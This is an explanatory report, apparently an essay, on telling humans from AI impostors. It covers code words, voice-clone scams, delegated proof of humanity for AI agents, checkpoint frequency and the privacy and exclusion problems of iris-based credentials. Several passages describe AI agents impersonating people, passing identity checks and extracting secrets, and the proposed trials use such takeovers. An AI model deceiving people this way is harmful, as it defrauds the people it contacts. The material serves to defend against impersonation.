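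| Length of writing session | Checkpoints | Chance that the forger passes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 74% |
| 15 minutes | 30 | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 hour | 120 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

The figures for the two longer sessions include Condrey's correction for the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints, which counts 30 checkpoints as about 24. The calculation otherwise treats each checkpoint as a fresh chance to catch the forger. Condrey calls the correction a heuristic, and it may be too optimistic, because a forger who gets past one checkpoint can probably use the same method at the next.

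### When an AI writes with permission

In situation 2, the reporter has asked an AI assistant to answer for her. If the system required her to be present for every message, the assistant couldn't answer in her absence. The assistant could instead present proof that a human has authorised it.

World began letting people delegate their proof of humanity to AI agents in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that the delegation is cryptographic and requires a verified World ID, and that World then calls the agent a "human-backed agent". According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, the user connects their proof of humanity, generates an API key (a code that one program uses to identify itself to another) and links an agent such as Claude Code. Websites can then confirm that the agent is acting for a verified human.

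This is useful to a business that wants to know how many people are behind its visitors. For example, a ticket seller could limit each person to two tickets, even if someone sent 50 agents. It is much less useful to the editor, because the reporter proves she is human when she sets the agent up, and the agent can keep presenting that proof while she is asleep or locked in a room. A coercer could force her to link his AI to her World ID once, and the AI could then attach genuine proof of a human to every message it sent. An impostor could also link an agent to his own World ID, since the proof shows that a human is behind the agent but not which one.

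Open delegation has one advantage over the secret lending that Adler and colleagues worried about, because the recipient can know that an agent is involved. A report on delegated authority from the Decentralized Identity Foundation lists properties that people rely on when they share access in the physical world. Several would help the editor. The reporter should be able to delegate only some of her permissions, so that her assistant could arrange meetings but not ask for a source's details. She should be able to withdraw the delegation, preferably without needing her phone, which a thief may have taken. It should also be clear who is responsible for what the agent does. The report also calls for letting people pass on permissions delegated to them, which is convenient but could leave the editor dealing with an agent several steps removed from the reporter.

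### "Approved by" and "written by"

A message from an AI assistant could have at least three different relationships to the reporter:

- Written by her: she composed the words, and the assistant only sent them.
- Approved by her: the assistant composed the words, and she read this exact message and agreed to send it.
- Sent under her authority: she gave the assistant general permission beforehand and may never have seen the message.

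Proof that a human is behind an agent supports only the third description. Approval requires a separate step, which some companies now offer. *World ID expands human verification for AI agents and apps* lists carrying proof of a human and requesting that human's approval as separate abilities of an agent. It also describes how the software company Vercel lets developers require a verified person's approval partway through an agent's work. Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents.

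When a message requests a source's phone number, the editor needs to know that the reporter approved it, but it doesn't matter to him who wrote it. The assistant could draft the message and show it on the reporter's phone. If she approved it, the phone would sign a hash of that exact text, so the assistant couldn't change "Anna" to "Omar" afterwards. The editor's app should then label the message "drafted by AI, approved by the reporter", because he might take a plain "verified human" label to mean that she wrote it.

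General permission is enough for a question about when her train arrives, and if she had to approve every such message, she could become careless about the ones that matter. Approval also doesn't show that she is acting freely, since a coercer can force her to approve a message as easily as to write one.

### How often to repeat a check

A takeover that begins at a random moment can last, on average, half the interval between checks, or 12 hours with daily checks and 30 minutes with hourly checks. In situation 4, the takeover begins just after a check, so it can last the whole interval.

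A simple model shows how to balance this risk against the nuisance of checking. Suppose each check costs *c* in lost time and wrongly rejected people, takeovers happen at a rate of λ per hour, and each does harm worth *L* for every hour it continues. If a coercer always starts just after a check and the next one stops him, checking every *T* hours has a total cost per hour of

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*

The total is lowest when *T* = √(*c*/λ*L*), so if takeovers became four times as common, it would make sense to check twice as often.

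In the model, harm builds up steadily, which may be true of an AI that gradually collects gossip from the reporter's colleagues. But a request for a source's phone number can do all its harm in one message. That message could arrive before the next check, however short the interval, so the editor should ask for a check on the request itself.

What remains unclear is whether checking every message protects people better than checking only dangerous requests. Gharib and colleagues measured the speed of their checks, and Condrey simulated forgeries, but neither compared different intervals in real conversations. An experiment could do this with pairs of colleagues who already write to each other. They would use a test app for a month, knowing that an AI might take over one side at some point, and researchers would assign each pair at random to one of four rules:

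1. one check at login
2. a new check every hour
3. a new check for every message
4. one check at login, and another for any request on an agreed list of dangerous ones.

Each pair would also have a harmless secret to protect. Just after one partner passed a check, an AI trained on that partner's old messages would take over the conversation and try to get the secret from the other. In half the takeovers the AI would work remotely, and in the other half a researcher would also have the partner's phone. The researchers would record how often the AI succeeded, what else it learned, how often genuine people failed a check and how many pairs gave up on the app. With about 80 takeovers under each rule, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the AI's success rate from 40% to 20%.

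If a single check at login protected the secrets as well as the other rules did, its supporters would be right. If checking only dangerous requests worked as well as checking every message, the extra checks would be hard to justify. But an AI might do serious damage through messages that nobody had thought to list as dangerous, such as a question about where a colleague is staying, and that would be a strong argument for checking every message. The takeovers with the phone would show how much these results depend on a check that can tell the reporter from someone else.

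## Do people carry out the checks when it matters?

A check doesn't help if the person who should run it forgets to. Supporters of code words think people will use them because they are simple, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends them as a tool that anyone can use. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports the same advice from a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion and warns that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. Some families have adopted code words without official help. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, describes one that did so after scammers used AI voices to fake family emergencies, targeting older people the family knew.

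Critics reply that people with lowered defences are also unlikely to ask for a code word. The target of one such scam said in Scientific American that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are. *Can You Tell It's AI?* argues that human perception can't be the main defence and that phone systems themselves may have to authenticate callers.

A code word can stop an impostor only if the two people have already agreed on one and the recipient asks for it and refuses the request when the answer is wrong. The real correspondent must also remember the word, or the recipient will refuse a genuine request.

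### How many people have a code word

Most people seem to like the idea of a safe word but have not set one up. In *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), a survey of 1,988 people by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 74% agreed that they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, but only 20% had done so. About two-thirds had never discussed AI scams with relatives or friends.

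Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of code words, or tested whether families still remember theirs after several months. The closest evidence comes from research on passwords. Merino and colleagues cite studies in which between 23% and 98% of people remembered their passwords, and an experiment in which one person in 20 failed to log in with pictures after a week, compared with six or seven in 20 with PINs or passwords. A family word may be easier to remember than a password because several people know it, but the family might not use it for years.

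Suppose that half of the people with a code word would ask for it during a frightening call, and that 90% of those would refuse a caller who didn't know it. With 20% of people having a word, code words would stop 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9% of impostors. If everyone who likes the idea set one up, the figure would rise to 33%. Supporters and critics mainly disagree about how many people would ask, and there is no good estimate of that.

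### When the voice and the number are familiar

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a paper listed by the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, describes a trial that closely resembled a real attack. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in the cloned voice that appeared to come from the volunteer's number.

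The researchers found the combination highly effective at persuading people to do what the caller asked. They analysed the participants' accounts for common themes, so the trial doesn't provide a reliable compliance rate. CISPA's summary doesn't mention anyone verifying the caller. Afterwards, the only immediate defence the participants could think of was code words that scammers would find hard to guess. Hanging up and calling back would also have worked. The participants' answer supports the advice to agree on a code word, but it's much easier to think of a defence after a call than to use one during it.

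Victims of real fraud describe a similar problem. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schaub (2025) interviewed seven people about deepfake fraud they had experienced. The researchers screened 336 people to find these seven, and did not technically verify their accounts. The interviewees mostly judged a message by whether it was plausible. If it suited the relationship and the emotions seemed right, they tended to overlook flaws in the picture or sound.

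The interviewees were most vulnerable to impostors posing as people they knew moderately well, such as former classmates, distant relatives and coworkers. They were more sceptical of requests from near-strangers. One interviewee immediately recognised that a video of her sister was fake. Another got a message with a former classmate's name and face, and it felt personal because it used the interviewee's nickname. This vulnerability to impostors posing as acquaintances is a problem for code words, because people are most likely to agree on one with their closest relatives and may never think to do so with a coworker.

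### Does the story matter more than the voice?

If people judge by plausibility, a good story should matter more than a perfect voice. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested this with 4,100 American adults and interviewed another 12 people in depth. Each participant in the main experiment heard or read one randomly chosen call, rated the caller and said whether they would comply. The calls covered five scams and used six AI voice systems as well as human speakers.

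Overall, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The figure reached 36% for a call in which the cloned voice of a distressed sister asked for help. How persuasive people found the caller predicted their answer better than how human the voice sounded, whether or not they believed they were listening to an AI.

That result alone doesn't prove that the script matters more, because a natural voice can make a script more persuasive, and people may have rated the caller as persuasive because they had already decided to comply. A comparison between scams is better evidence. The same five AI voices delivered a donation request and a call supposedly from Mastercard, and the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation request as for the Mastercard call. The odds were more than five times as high for the sister's call, but that call also used a different voice, so the script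 may not explain the whole difference.

These figures are not success rates for real scams, because they include people who were unsure, nobody lost money, and everyone who heard the sister's call heard the same prepared recording, not their own sister. They do suggest that people should decide when to run a check based on what is being requested. An editor who asks for a code word only when a voice sounds artificial will miss a scam that uses a convincing story and a realistic voice.

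### Comparing codes on encrypted calls

People also make mistakes when they do carry out a check. In *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (2015), Shirvanian and Saxena tested the comparison that encrypted calling apps use to reveal an interceptor, with 128 people recruited online. Participants first listened to a minute of someone's voice, then saw a code on their screen and heard a voice read out a code. They were supposed to accept the call only if the codes matched and the voice was the one they had heard earlier. Half the participants compared two-word codes and half compared four-word codes.

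| What participants heard | Error | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right voice, right code | False rejection | 22% | 25% |
| Right voice, one word wrong | False acceptance | About 30% | 52% |
| Right voice, every word wrong | False acceptance | 26% | 32% |
| Another person's voice, right code | False acceptance | 40% | 38% |
| Software imitation of the voice, right code | False acceptance | 44% | 39% |

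Participants accepted a completely wrong two-word code 26% of the time. In theory, an interceptor has a one in 65,536 chance of producing a matching code, so the wrong codes were accepted about 17,000 times as often as they should have been. People made more mistakes with four-word codes, which should have been 65,536 times as secure. Comparing every word takes attention, and participants typically spent only three or four seconds on each code.

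The voice results are now mainly of historical interest. Participants had known each speaker for only a minute, and they accepted another person's unaltered voice nearly as often as an imitation. Friends would presumably do better, but voice cloning has improved greatly since 2015.

Three-quarters of the test calls were attacks, so participants had good reason to be careful. Someone who has made hundreds of calls without an attack may not read the code. On the other hand, people working through 64 test calls for a small payment may get bored and make mistakes they would avoid if their own safety were at stake.

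### Choosing the real credential

The study of fake voting credentials by Merino and colleagues is more encouraging. They invited passers-by in a suburban park in Boston to register and vote in a mock election. They offered 120 people the chance to make fake credentials, and 92 made at least one. When the researchers asked these 92 to cast a vote that would count, 83 (90%) used their real credential.

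One of the nine who failed had thrown the real credential away. The other eight had marked their envelopes clearly enough to tell them apart, so poor labelling doesn't explain their mistakes. Merino and colleagues suggest that some may have forgotten or misread the instructions, or treated the researcher as a coercer and deliberately used a fake credential. A few participants did hide their credentials under the table.

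The study also tested whether people would notice a rigged registration kiosk. For 60 participants, the kiosk kept the real credential and handed over a fake one. The only visible sign was that two steps came in the wrong order. Half of these participants had watched a video that explained how to recognise a hacked kiosk, and 47% of that half reported the problem to the researcher. Only 10% of those who had watched a video without the warning did.

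In each half, about three more people mentioned the problem in a survey afterwards, so they had apparently noticed something odd but not spoken up. Some may have been unsure, since about 8% of people who used an honest kiosk also reported something odd in the survey.

### Why a calm study says little about a threat

The 90% figure shows that people can tell their credentials apart less than half an hour after learning what a fake one is. A coerced voter also has to hand over the fake credential, lie convincingly about it and keep the real one hidden, perhaps for months. Merino and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recreate coercion or test memory over a long period.

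Studies run in calm conditions also remind people to do the check. Merino and colleagues told participants to use the real credential, and Shirvanian and Saxena told theirs to compare the codes. In real life, a frightened recipient has to think of the check without help. Even asking people whether they are suspicious can make them suspicious. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a video of a fake prosecutor phoning a victim and were asked at each stage whether they thought it was a scam. Those questions are a good way to find out which lines sound suspicious, but people don't get them during a real scam call.

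An impostor can also respond when the editor hesitates, by crying, saying the battery is about to die or pleading with the editor to hurry. A recording can't do this, so experiments that use recordings may underestimate the pressure. The cloned-voice trial came closer to real conditions because the voice and number belonged to someone the participant knew, but it was too small to measure how often people verify a caller.

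### What the recipient does with a warning

Frequent false alarms can teach recipients to ignore a check. Suppose an editor asks reporters for a code word 50 times a year, and they forget it 4% of the time. He will see two false alarms a year. If an impostor tries to deceive him once in ten years, he will see about 20 false alarms for every impostor. He might then assume that the impostor is just another reporter who forgot the word, much as staff in London explained away their captured agents' missing security checks in 1942.

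Embarrassment can stop people from telling anyone about a scam. According to CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), 34% of scam victims who never told anyone said embarrassment had held them back, and 72% of employees who fell for a scam had not discussed it with a colleague before responding. Both figures are about talking to a third person. Asking the caller to prove who they are could be even more awkward, particularly if the caller seems to be the recipient's boss.

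Mistakes can also damage friendships. Zhang and colleagues interviewed one person who refused to believe a friend who said a suspicious video of her was fake, and the friendship ended. An editor who challenges a genuine reporter may offend her. The simplest solution is to ask everyone for the code word whenever they make a dangerous request, so that asking implies no distrust of anyone in particular. James Roberts, who runs CommBank's fraud and scams team, similarly wants people to check with someone else as routinely as they check the amount before a payment.

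Even people who become suspicious often don't know what to do next. In CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026), a survey and experiment with 3,157 Australians, 30% of scam victims said they had suspected a scam but went ahead. Hindsight may inflate that figure, because people who know they were deceived may remember more doubt than they felt. In the same research, 87% of victims had made no independent check before they realised they had been scammed. Many hadn't thought it necessary or hadn't known how or where to check.

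People who are better at spotting scams are not always more likely to check. CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* found that people over 65 correctly classified 64% of mock investment offers, compared with 60% for people aged 18 to 24, but were less likely to check information or seek a second opinion. An editor therefore needs a plan as well as a code word. Before the reporter leaves, she and the editor could write down which number he should call if she gets the word wrong, which colleague to tell and what to say to her in the meantime.

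### Would automatic checks do better?

People don't have to remember a check that runs automatically, such as CallShield's check of the caller's phone. Customers do have to remember to use CommBank's CallerCheck, which lets them confirm through the bank's app that a caller works for the bank, and they may not think of it if they are panicking.

If the system only warns people, they still have to act on the warning. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) provides some evidence that they will. The researchers phoned 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people with simulated scams in everyday settings. Participants heard no warning, a short spoken warning or one that explained the context of the call. The researchers recorded responses such as hanging up or pressing 1 as the caller asked. But these were ordinary scam calls, and people may find it easier to heed a warning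 when the caller is a stranger than when the caller sounds like their daughter crying.

A system that blocks suspicious calls would not depend on the recipient, but its false rejections would be more serious because it might cut off a real daughter calling from a borrowed phone.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could recruit pairs of relatives, friends and coworkers and assign each pair at random to one of four groups:

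| Group | Preparation | What happens during a call |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | They read a leaflet about cloned voices | The recipient has no special help |
| Code word | They also agree on a word in person | The recipient has to remember to ask |
| Code word with practice | They also practise face to face every month | The recipient has to remember to ask |
| Automatic check | They read the leaflet and install an app that shares a key between their phones | The app warns the recipient if the caller fails the check |

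Six months later, one member of each pair would receive two urgent requests for a small sum of money, a few weeks apart and in random order. One would come from a clone of their partner's voice, apparently calling from the partner's number, and the other from the real partner on a borrowed phone. The genuine call is essential because without it, a group that refused every request would seem perfectly protected. Researchers would record whether recipients tried to verify the caller, whether the real partner remembered the word, whether recipients sent the money, and what they did after a failed check.

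For the trial to be ethical, participants would have to agree in advance to receive unannounced test calls during the year. No call would mention a kidnapping or an injury, the partner would be ready to reassure the recipient straight afterwards, and the researchers would return any money. Researchers have already made randomised scam calls with ethical approval, for the 2019 study *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*. Knowing about the test calls would make everyone more alert, so the success rates would probably be too high, but the comparison between groups would still be fair.

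With about 290 pairs in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% compliance in one group and 20% in another. If the group that agreed on a code word just once did as well as the app group, the supporters of simple methods would be right. If people with code words rarely asked for them, the critics would be right that people forget. If recipients saw the app's warning and sent the money anyway, automatic warnings would not be enough either.

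Testing duress codes would require a separate experiment, because researchers can't ethically threaten people. Pairs could agree on a duress word and, months later, an actor playing a coercer could visit one partner and tell them to phone the other and ask for money. The pair would win $100 if the person called recognised the warning and the actor did not. Success in a game would not prove that the method works when someone is in real danger. But if most pairs forgot the word or missed the warning, even with a reward and nothing to fear, people would be unwise to rely on a duress word in a kidnapping.

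## What do the checks reveal, and whom do they exclude?

A check that stops every impostor can still harm genuine people by exposing something they wanted to keep private or turning them away. Most of the debate about these harms concerns personhood credentials, because a website could ask every visitor for one.

Adler and colleagues defend the credentials on privacy grounds. They fear that institutions overwhelmed by AI-run deception will resort to identity systems that link a person's legal name with a complete record of what they do online. They mention a proposal by two Chinese government bodies for a national system that ties online activity to legal identities. A credential that proves only that its holder is a person would reveal much less. Critics object to the routine demand for proof, however little the proof reveals. Someone who can now post anonymously would first have to get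 a credential from an issuer, which could refuse.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare credentials with different alternatives. An anonymous proof improves privacy if a forum would otherwise require a passport, but reduces it if the forum would otherwise require nothing.

Adler and colleagues list four risks themselves: unequal access, damage to free expression, too much power for issuers and services, and attacks or errors.

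### What each method collects

| Method | What it collects | Who holds it | Can anyone link her uses? | What a breach exposes | Can she replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word | A word or a shared memory | The two people, plus any device where they typed it | No outsider can | The word, and perhaps something intimate | Yes, by agreeing on another |
| Liveness check on a call | Her face or voice, and often her surroundings | Whoever runs the check, if they keep the recording | Yes, by her face or voice | Material for cloning her | No |
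| Iris-based credential | Pictures of her eyes and face | Her phone, plus the organisations that compare iris data | Not through the pseudonyms | Data derived from her irises | She can replace the key but not her eyes |
| Document-based credential | Passport or identity card details | The issuer | Not through the pseudonyms, if the issuer keeps no revealing logs | Who has enrolled | Yes, with a new document |
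| Device signature | A public key and sometimes an app identifier | Her phone keeps the private key, and a server keeps the public one | Yes, wherever she uses the same key | Which keys belong to which accounts | Yes, with a new key |

Code words reveal the least to outsiders, but they only work between people who already know each other. A liveness check on a call needs no earlier record of the caller, but if a service keeps the recordings, a thief could use them to clone the people the check was meant to protect.

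Device signatures can also reveal which messages came from the same phone. An editor can recognise a reporter's phone by the identifier in its A-Tag signatures, and so can anyone else who collects them. If the reporter used the same app for work messages and anonymous posts, the signatures would connect the two. Passkeys avoid this by creating a separate key for each website.

### Is a split iris code anonymous?

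The iris is the hardest of these secrets to replace, and regulators in several countries have examined how World handles it. According to Bavaria's data protection authority (BayLDA, 2025), World argued that its iris codes were not personal data because nothing connected them with a name or a World ID. It added that nobody else had the cameras and algorithm needed to reproduce a code. It also said it wanted to know only whether a newcomer was a unique human, not who that person was.

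The authority did not accept this. It reprimanded World for storing the codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024 and ordered it to get people's explicit consent for comparing them.

World had meanwhile replaced the codes with data split among several organisations. In a simplified example, suppose one digit of a code is 7. The system picks two random digits, 9 and 2, and gives each to a different organisation. It gives a third organisation the digit 6, because 9 + 2 + 6 = 17, which ends in 7. Any two organisations that pooled their digits would learn nothing about the original digit, but all three together can calculate whether a new code matches an old one.

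Splitting the code protects it from a thief who breaks into one organisation, but not if all the organisations cooperate or a government can force them to. In 2024 one of these organisations was World's own European subsidiary, and World pointed to contractual penalties for merging the pieces.

Colombia's regulator went further, holding that encrypting or splitting biometric data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual, as Moss (2026) reports in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*. This is persuasive, because World's system has to recognise eyes it has already scanned. Someone who could run the comparison on a detained dissident would presumably learn that she had enrolled, though not which accounts were hers.

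World's newer design keeps the pictures on the user's phone. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD, 2026) questioned whether this gives users full control, since they seem able to reach the data only through Tools for Humanity's app. It also pointed out that comparing someone with her own stored picture can be less intrusive than searching for her among everyone enrolled, because the search affects many more people. It wanted the company to consider whether a method without biometrics would work equally well, and found nothing in the company's privacy documents about the legal basis for using biometric data. The authority was warning of possible violations and did not find that World had broken the law.

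### Why erasure conflicts with one credential each

BayLDA also ordered World to let people have their iris data erased. Its president, Michael Will, emphasised this right above all in a press release (BayLDA, 2024). World replied that relying on consent, which people can withdraw, would "fatally defeat the purpose" of its system.

World has a point. Suppose a forum bans someone for abuse. If she has her iris data erased and enrols again, she gets a new key and can return to the forum under a new pseudonym. Cancelling her old key would prevent her from holding two credentials at once, but it would not preserve the ban. Making her wait a year before enrolling again would preserve the ban for that year, but only if the system kept a record of her iris in the meantime.

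No system can limit people to one credential for life and also delete all record of them on request. A document-based issuer has the same problem, but it has to keep a passport number, which is less sensitive than an iris and changes when the holder gets a new passport.

### Paying people to enrol

World has often given people its digital currency in exchange for eye scans. In Kenya, according to the regulator's submissions to the High Court, newcomers were offered 25 tokens, worth about $45, and operators earned money for each person they enrolled. World and its partners told the court that people had taken part voluntarily and knew what they were agreeing to.

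In the judgment, published by Kenya Law (2025), the judge ruled that the consent was not free, not specific and not informed. Operators had installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf, and World had relied on a single consent for several uses of the data. The judge called the tokens a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

Regulators elsewhere raised the same concern. The Philippine privacy commission considered the payments undue influence and iris scans "excessive and not necessary" for proving humanity, according to GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*. In Colombia, World answered that the tokens were optional and that people had confirmed their consent several times, heise's *Data protection violation* reports. World also said it stored no biometric data, which is true only if split iris codes don't count as biometric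 data.

World told Brazil's regulator, ANPD, that it had separated the payment from the scan and would rely on fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal basis. In ANPD's *VOTO Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025), a director voted against letting World resume on these terms because too little evidence supported the request.

Payment alone doesn't make consent worthless, since people also accept money for taking part in research. But $45 is much harder for someone short of food to refuse than for a well-paid office worker, and neither can get new irises if they regret the scan. The rewards may also make the credentials less useful as evidence, because someone who enrolled only for the money has less to lose by selling theirs.

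Tools for Humanity told the Spanish regulator that it would try rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. Offering no reward would better test how many people want the credential for its own sake.

### Where the cases stand

- **Portugal:** The regulator suspended iris scanning for 90 days in March 2024 after complaints that World had scanned minors. Biometric Update's *Portugal orders Worldcoin to stop collecting iris biometrics for 90 days* quotes its finding that World had no way of checking ages.
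- **Bavaria:** World appealed against the December 2024 decision, according to Euronews (2024). The deadlines for erasing data start only when the decision is final.
- **Kenya:** In May 2025 the High Court gave World seven days to delete the data. It also banned further collection without a proper impact assessment, or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency. The regulator confirmed in January 2026 that World had deleted everything, as reported in Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).
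- **Brazil:** The regulator's board upheld its ban on paying for iris scans in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*.
- **Philippines:** The privacy commission told Tools for Humanity in October 2025 to stop all processing of personal data, as BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* reports. The company said it would ask the commission to reconsider, according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025).
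- **Colombia:** The order to close permanently and delete all iris codes became final in June 2026, with no further appeal to the regulator.
- **Spain:** World had planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026. The regulator said that month that the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

These decisions concern one company's conduct, and several concern payments or poor explanations that another issuer could avoid. But the objections to splitting and to erasure would apply to any issuer that compares each newcomer's biometric data with everyone else's.

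### What users feared and preferred

For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 potential users in October 2024, nearly all of them in the United States or Europe. Participants watched a video explaining the credentials, discussed six situations in which they might need one, such as banking and social media, and sketched their own designs.

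Participants worried that issuers would have too much power, that the rules were unclear, that credentials might be fake and that people would misuse anonymity. Some couldn't tell how private the system was. One participant had heard of World ID but preferred email because she knew what information an email provider kept.

Participants mostly preferred to enrol with government documents, and trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profit organisations. Some made an exception for social media, where one participant did not want a government credential because she saw it as another layer of surveillance. Participants also disagreed about biometrics. One thought fingerprints were acceptable but faces were "too much", since street cameras could then follow him, while another would choose an iris scan as the most secure option.

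Many of their designs would improve security at the expense of privacy or access:

| Suggestion | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire after a set time | A thief can use one only briefly | Holders have to keep renewing |
| Different evidence for different services | People can keep sensitive data for important uses | More choices to understand |
| A video interview that includes a view of the whole room | The interviewer might notice a coercer | The interviewer sees inside the person's home |
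| Repeated face or fingerprint checks | Lending a credential becomes harder | More biometric data in use |
| Blocking unfamiliar places | A thief abroad cannot use the credential | Neither can a reporter abroad |

Of these checks, only the video interview is aimed at coercion. It could catch a coercer at enrolment, but not one who waits outside the room or arrives the next day.

The participants were not typical of the public. About two-thirds had a background in technology, 87% had a university degree, and none was older than 54. The study is useful for finding out what people might worry about, but 23 interviews can't show how common each worry is.

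### People the checks turn away

Supporters of credentials point out that existing checks exclude people too. Ide and Sharma cite research in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, on the first try. Someone who struggles with those puzzles might prefer to enrol once for a credential and avoid them from then on.

Enrolling can be an obstacle. One participant on the American west coast said travelling to an Orb wasn't practical. Another said a fingerprint scanner had trouble recognising his father, whose construction work had worn down his fingerprints. Estonia's digital identity requires smart-card hardware, and several other systems require a good camera and good lighting.

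Liveness checks exclude people in other ways. Someone who can't raise an arm can't cover her eye, and a blind caller may miss an instruction on the screen. A time limit works against anyone who moves slowly. Designers could offer a choice of challenges, but an impostor would pick the one his software fakes best.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate among a small group. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 40% of people with limited movement, who make up 5% of users, and 3% of everyone else. The overall rate would be 4.85%, which sounds tolerable.

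Firc and colleagues' 2026 experiment with visual challenges had six volunteers, too few to measure differences by skin tone, age or disability. Researchers would need about 435 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 5% and 10%.

### When proof is dangerous

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity lets people in oppressive states speak without fear of retribution, and they designed the credentials to preserve it. Suppose a dissident writes on a forum that requires a credential. The proof doesn't reveal her name, but the forum allows her only one account, so all her posts appear under the same pseudonym. If one post mentions a protest on her street, it could help the police identify her as the writer of them all. Without the limit, she could have opened a new account every month to make her posts harder to link.

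The forum could protect the dissident by giving her a new pseudonym each month, but then a harasser it banned in June could return in July.

A dissident who uses a credential to prove to a forum that she is human is safer when many other people have one. If the forum accepts only one issuer, and that issuer has enrolled 200 people in her city, police who know the writer lives there and obtain the issuer's records have only 200 suspects. If 200,000 people were enrolled, the records would hardly help them. The credentials are therefore least safe for dissidents when they are new, unless the issuer keeps no record of who has one.

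A victim of domestic abuse faces a different danger, because the person she fears may live with her. He may know her PIN, have her passport and be able to answer the same questions about shared memories. If he takes over her credential, the limit of one credential per person stops her from simply enrolling again with the same issuer, and recovering the credential may require the passport he has taken.

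An issuer could let a shelter vouch for her instead. The shelter would need to make sure no notice of the new credential went to her old phone. Impostors might try to exploit this exception, but without it, the people who most need to escape someone's control would find it hardest to prove who they are. A code word agreed with a friend is safer for her in one respect, because there is no app for her partner to find.

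### Who controls access

Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody has to depend on one. That works only if services accept them all. If most large websites accepted only World ID, the other issuers would offer little protection, and Colombians without a World ID could not enrol in their own country. Having more issuers would also weaken the limit on how many accounts each person can open.

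Credentials would also give services more power, because someone banned by mistake could no longer open another account, as she usually can now. If a website with ten million users wrongly banned one in 1,000, it would shut out 10,000 people. It could reduce the harm by letting bans expire and having a human hear appeals, though expiring bans would also let real abusers return.

Errors would matter more as people came to trust the credentials. One of Ide and Sharma's participants worried about a fake credential in an employment check. An employer who relied on credentials might look less carefully at the person presenting one. The supporters' best answer is that even an imperfect credential can make mass deception expensive, but that is little help to an employer checking one person.

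### What would settle the dispute

Independent audits could test the privacy claims. BayLDA could not yet verify World's statement that it had erased its old iris codes, whereas Kenya's regulator confirmed the deletion there after an audit. An auditor could also test the pseudonyms by having a thousand volunteers open accounts at two services, then trying to match each person's accounts using all the records that the services and the issuer keep. If the auditor did no better than chance, the supporters' central claim would be much stronger. Many correct matches would show that the records can link people's accounts despite the cryptography.

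Issuers and companies that sell liveness checks could publish error rates by skin tone, age and disability. Those rates should include people who give up as well as people the system rejects, since someone who can't follow the instructions may never finish an attempt.

Whether services accept alternatives may matter most. Researchers could ask people who can't or won't use a particular credential to open accounts at 100 services that request it, and record how many succeed, how long it takes and what other information they have to provide. If nearly all of them could easily open accounts another way, such as by visiting an office or using a different issuer, critics would have much less reason to fear exclusion. If the only alternative was to upload a passport, people would have to choose between using a credential they didn't want and giving up their anonymity.
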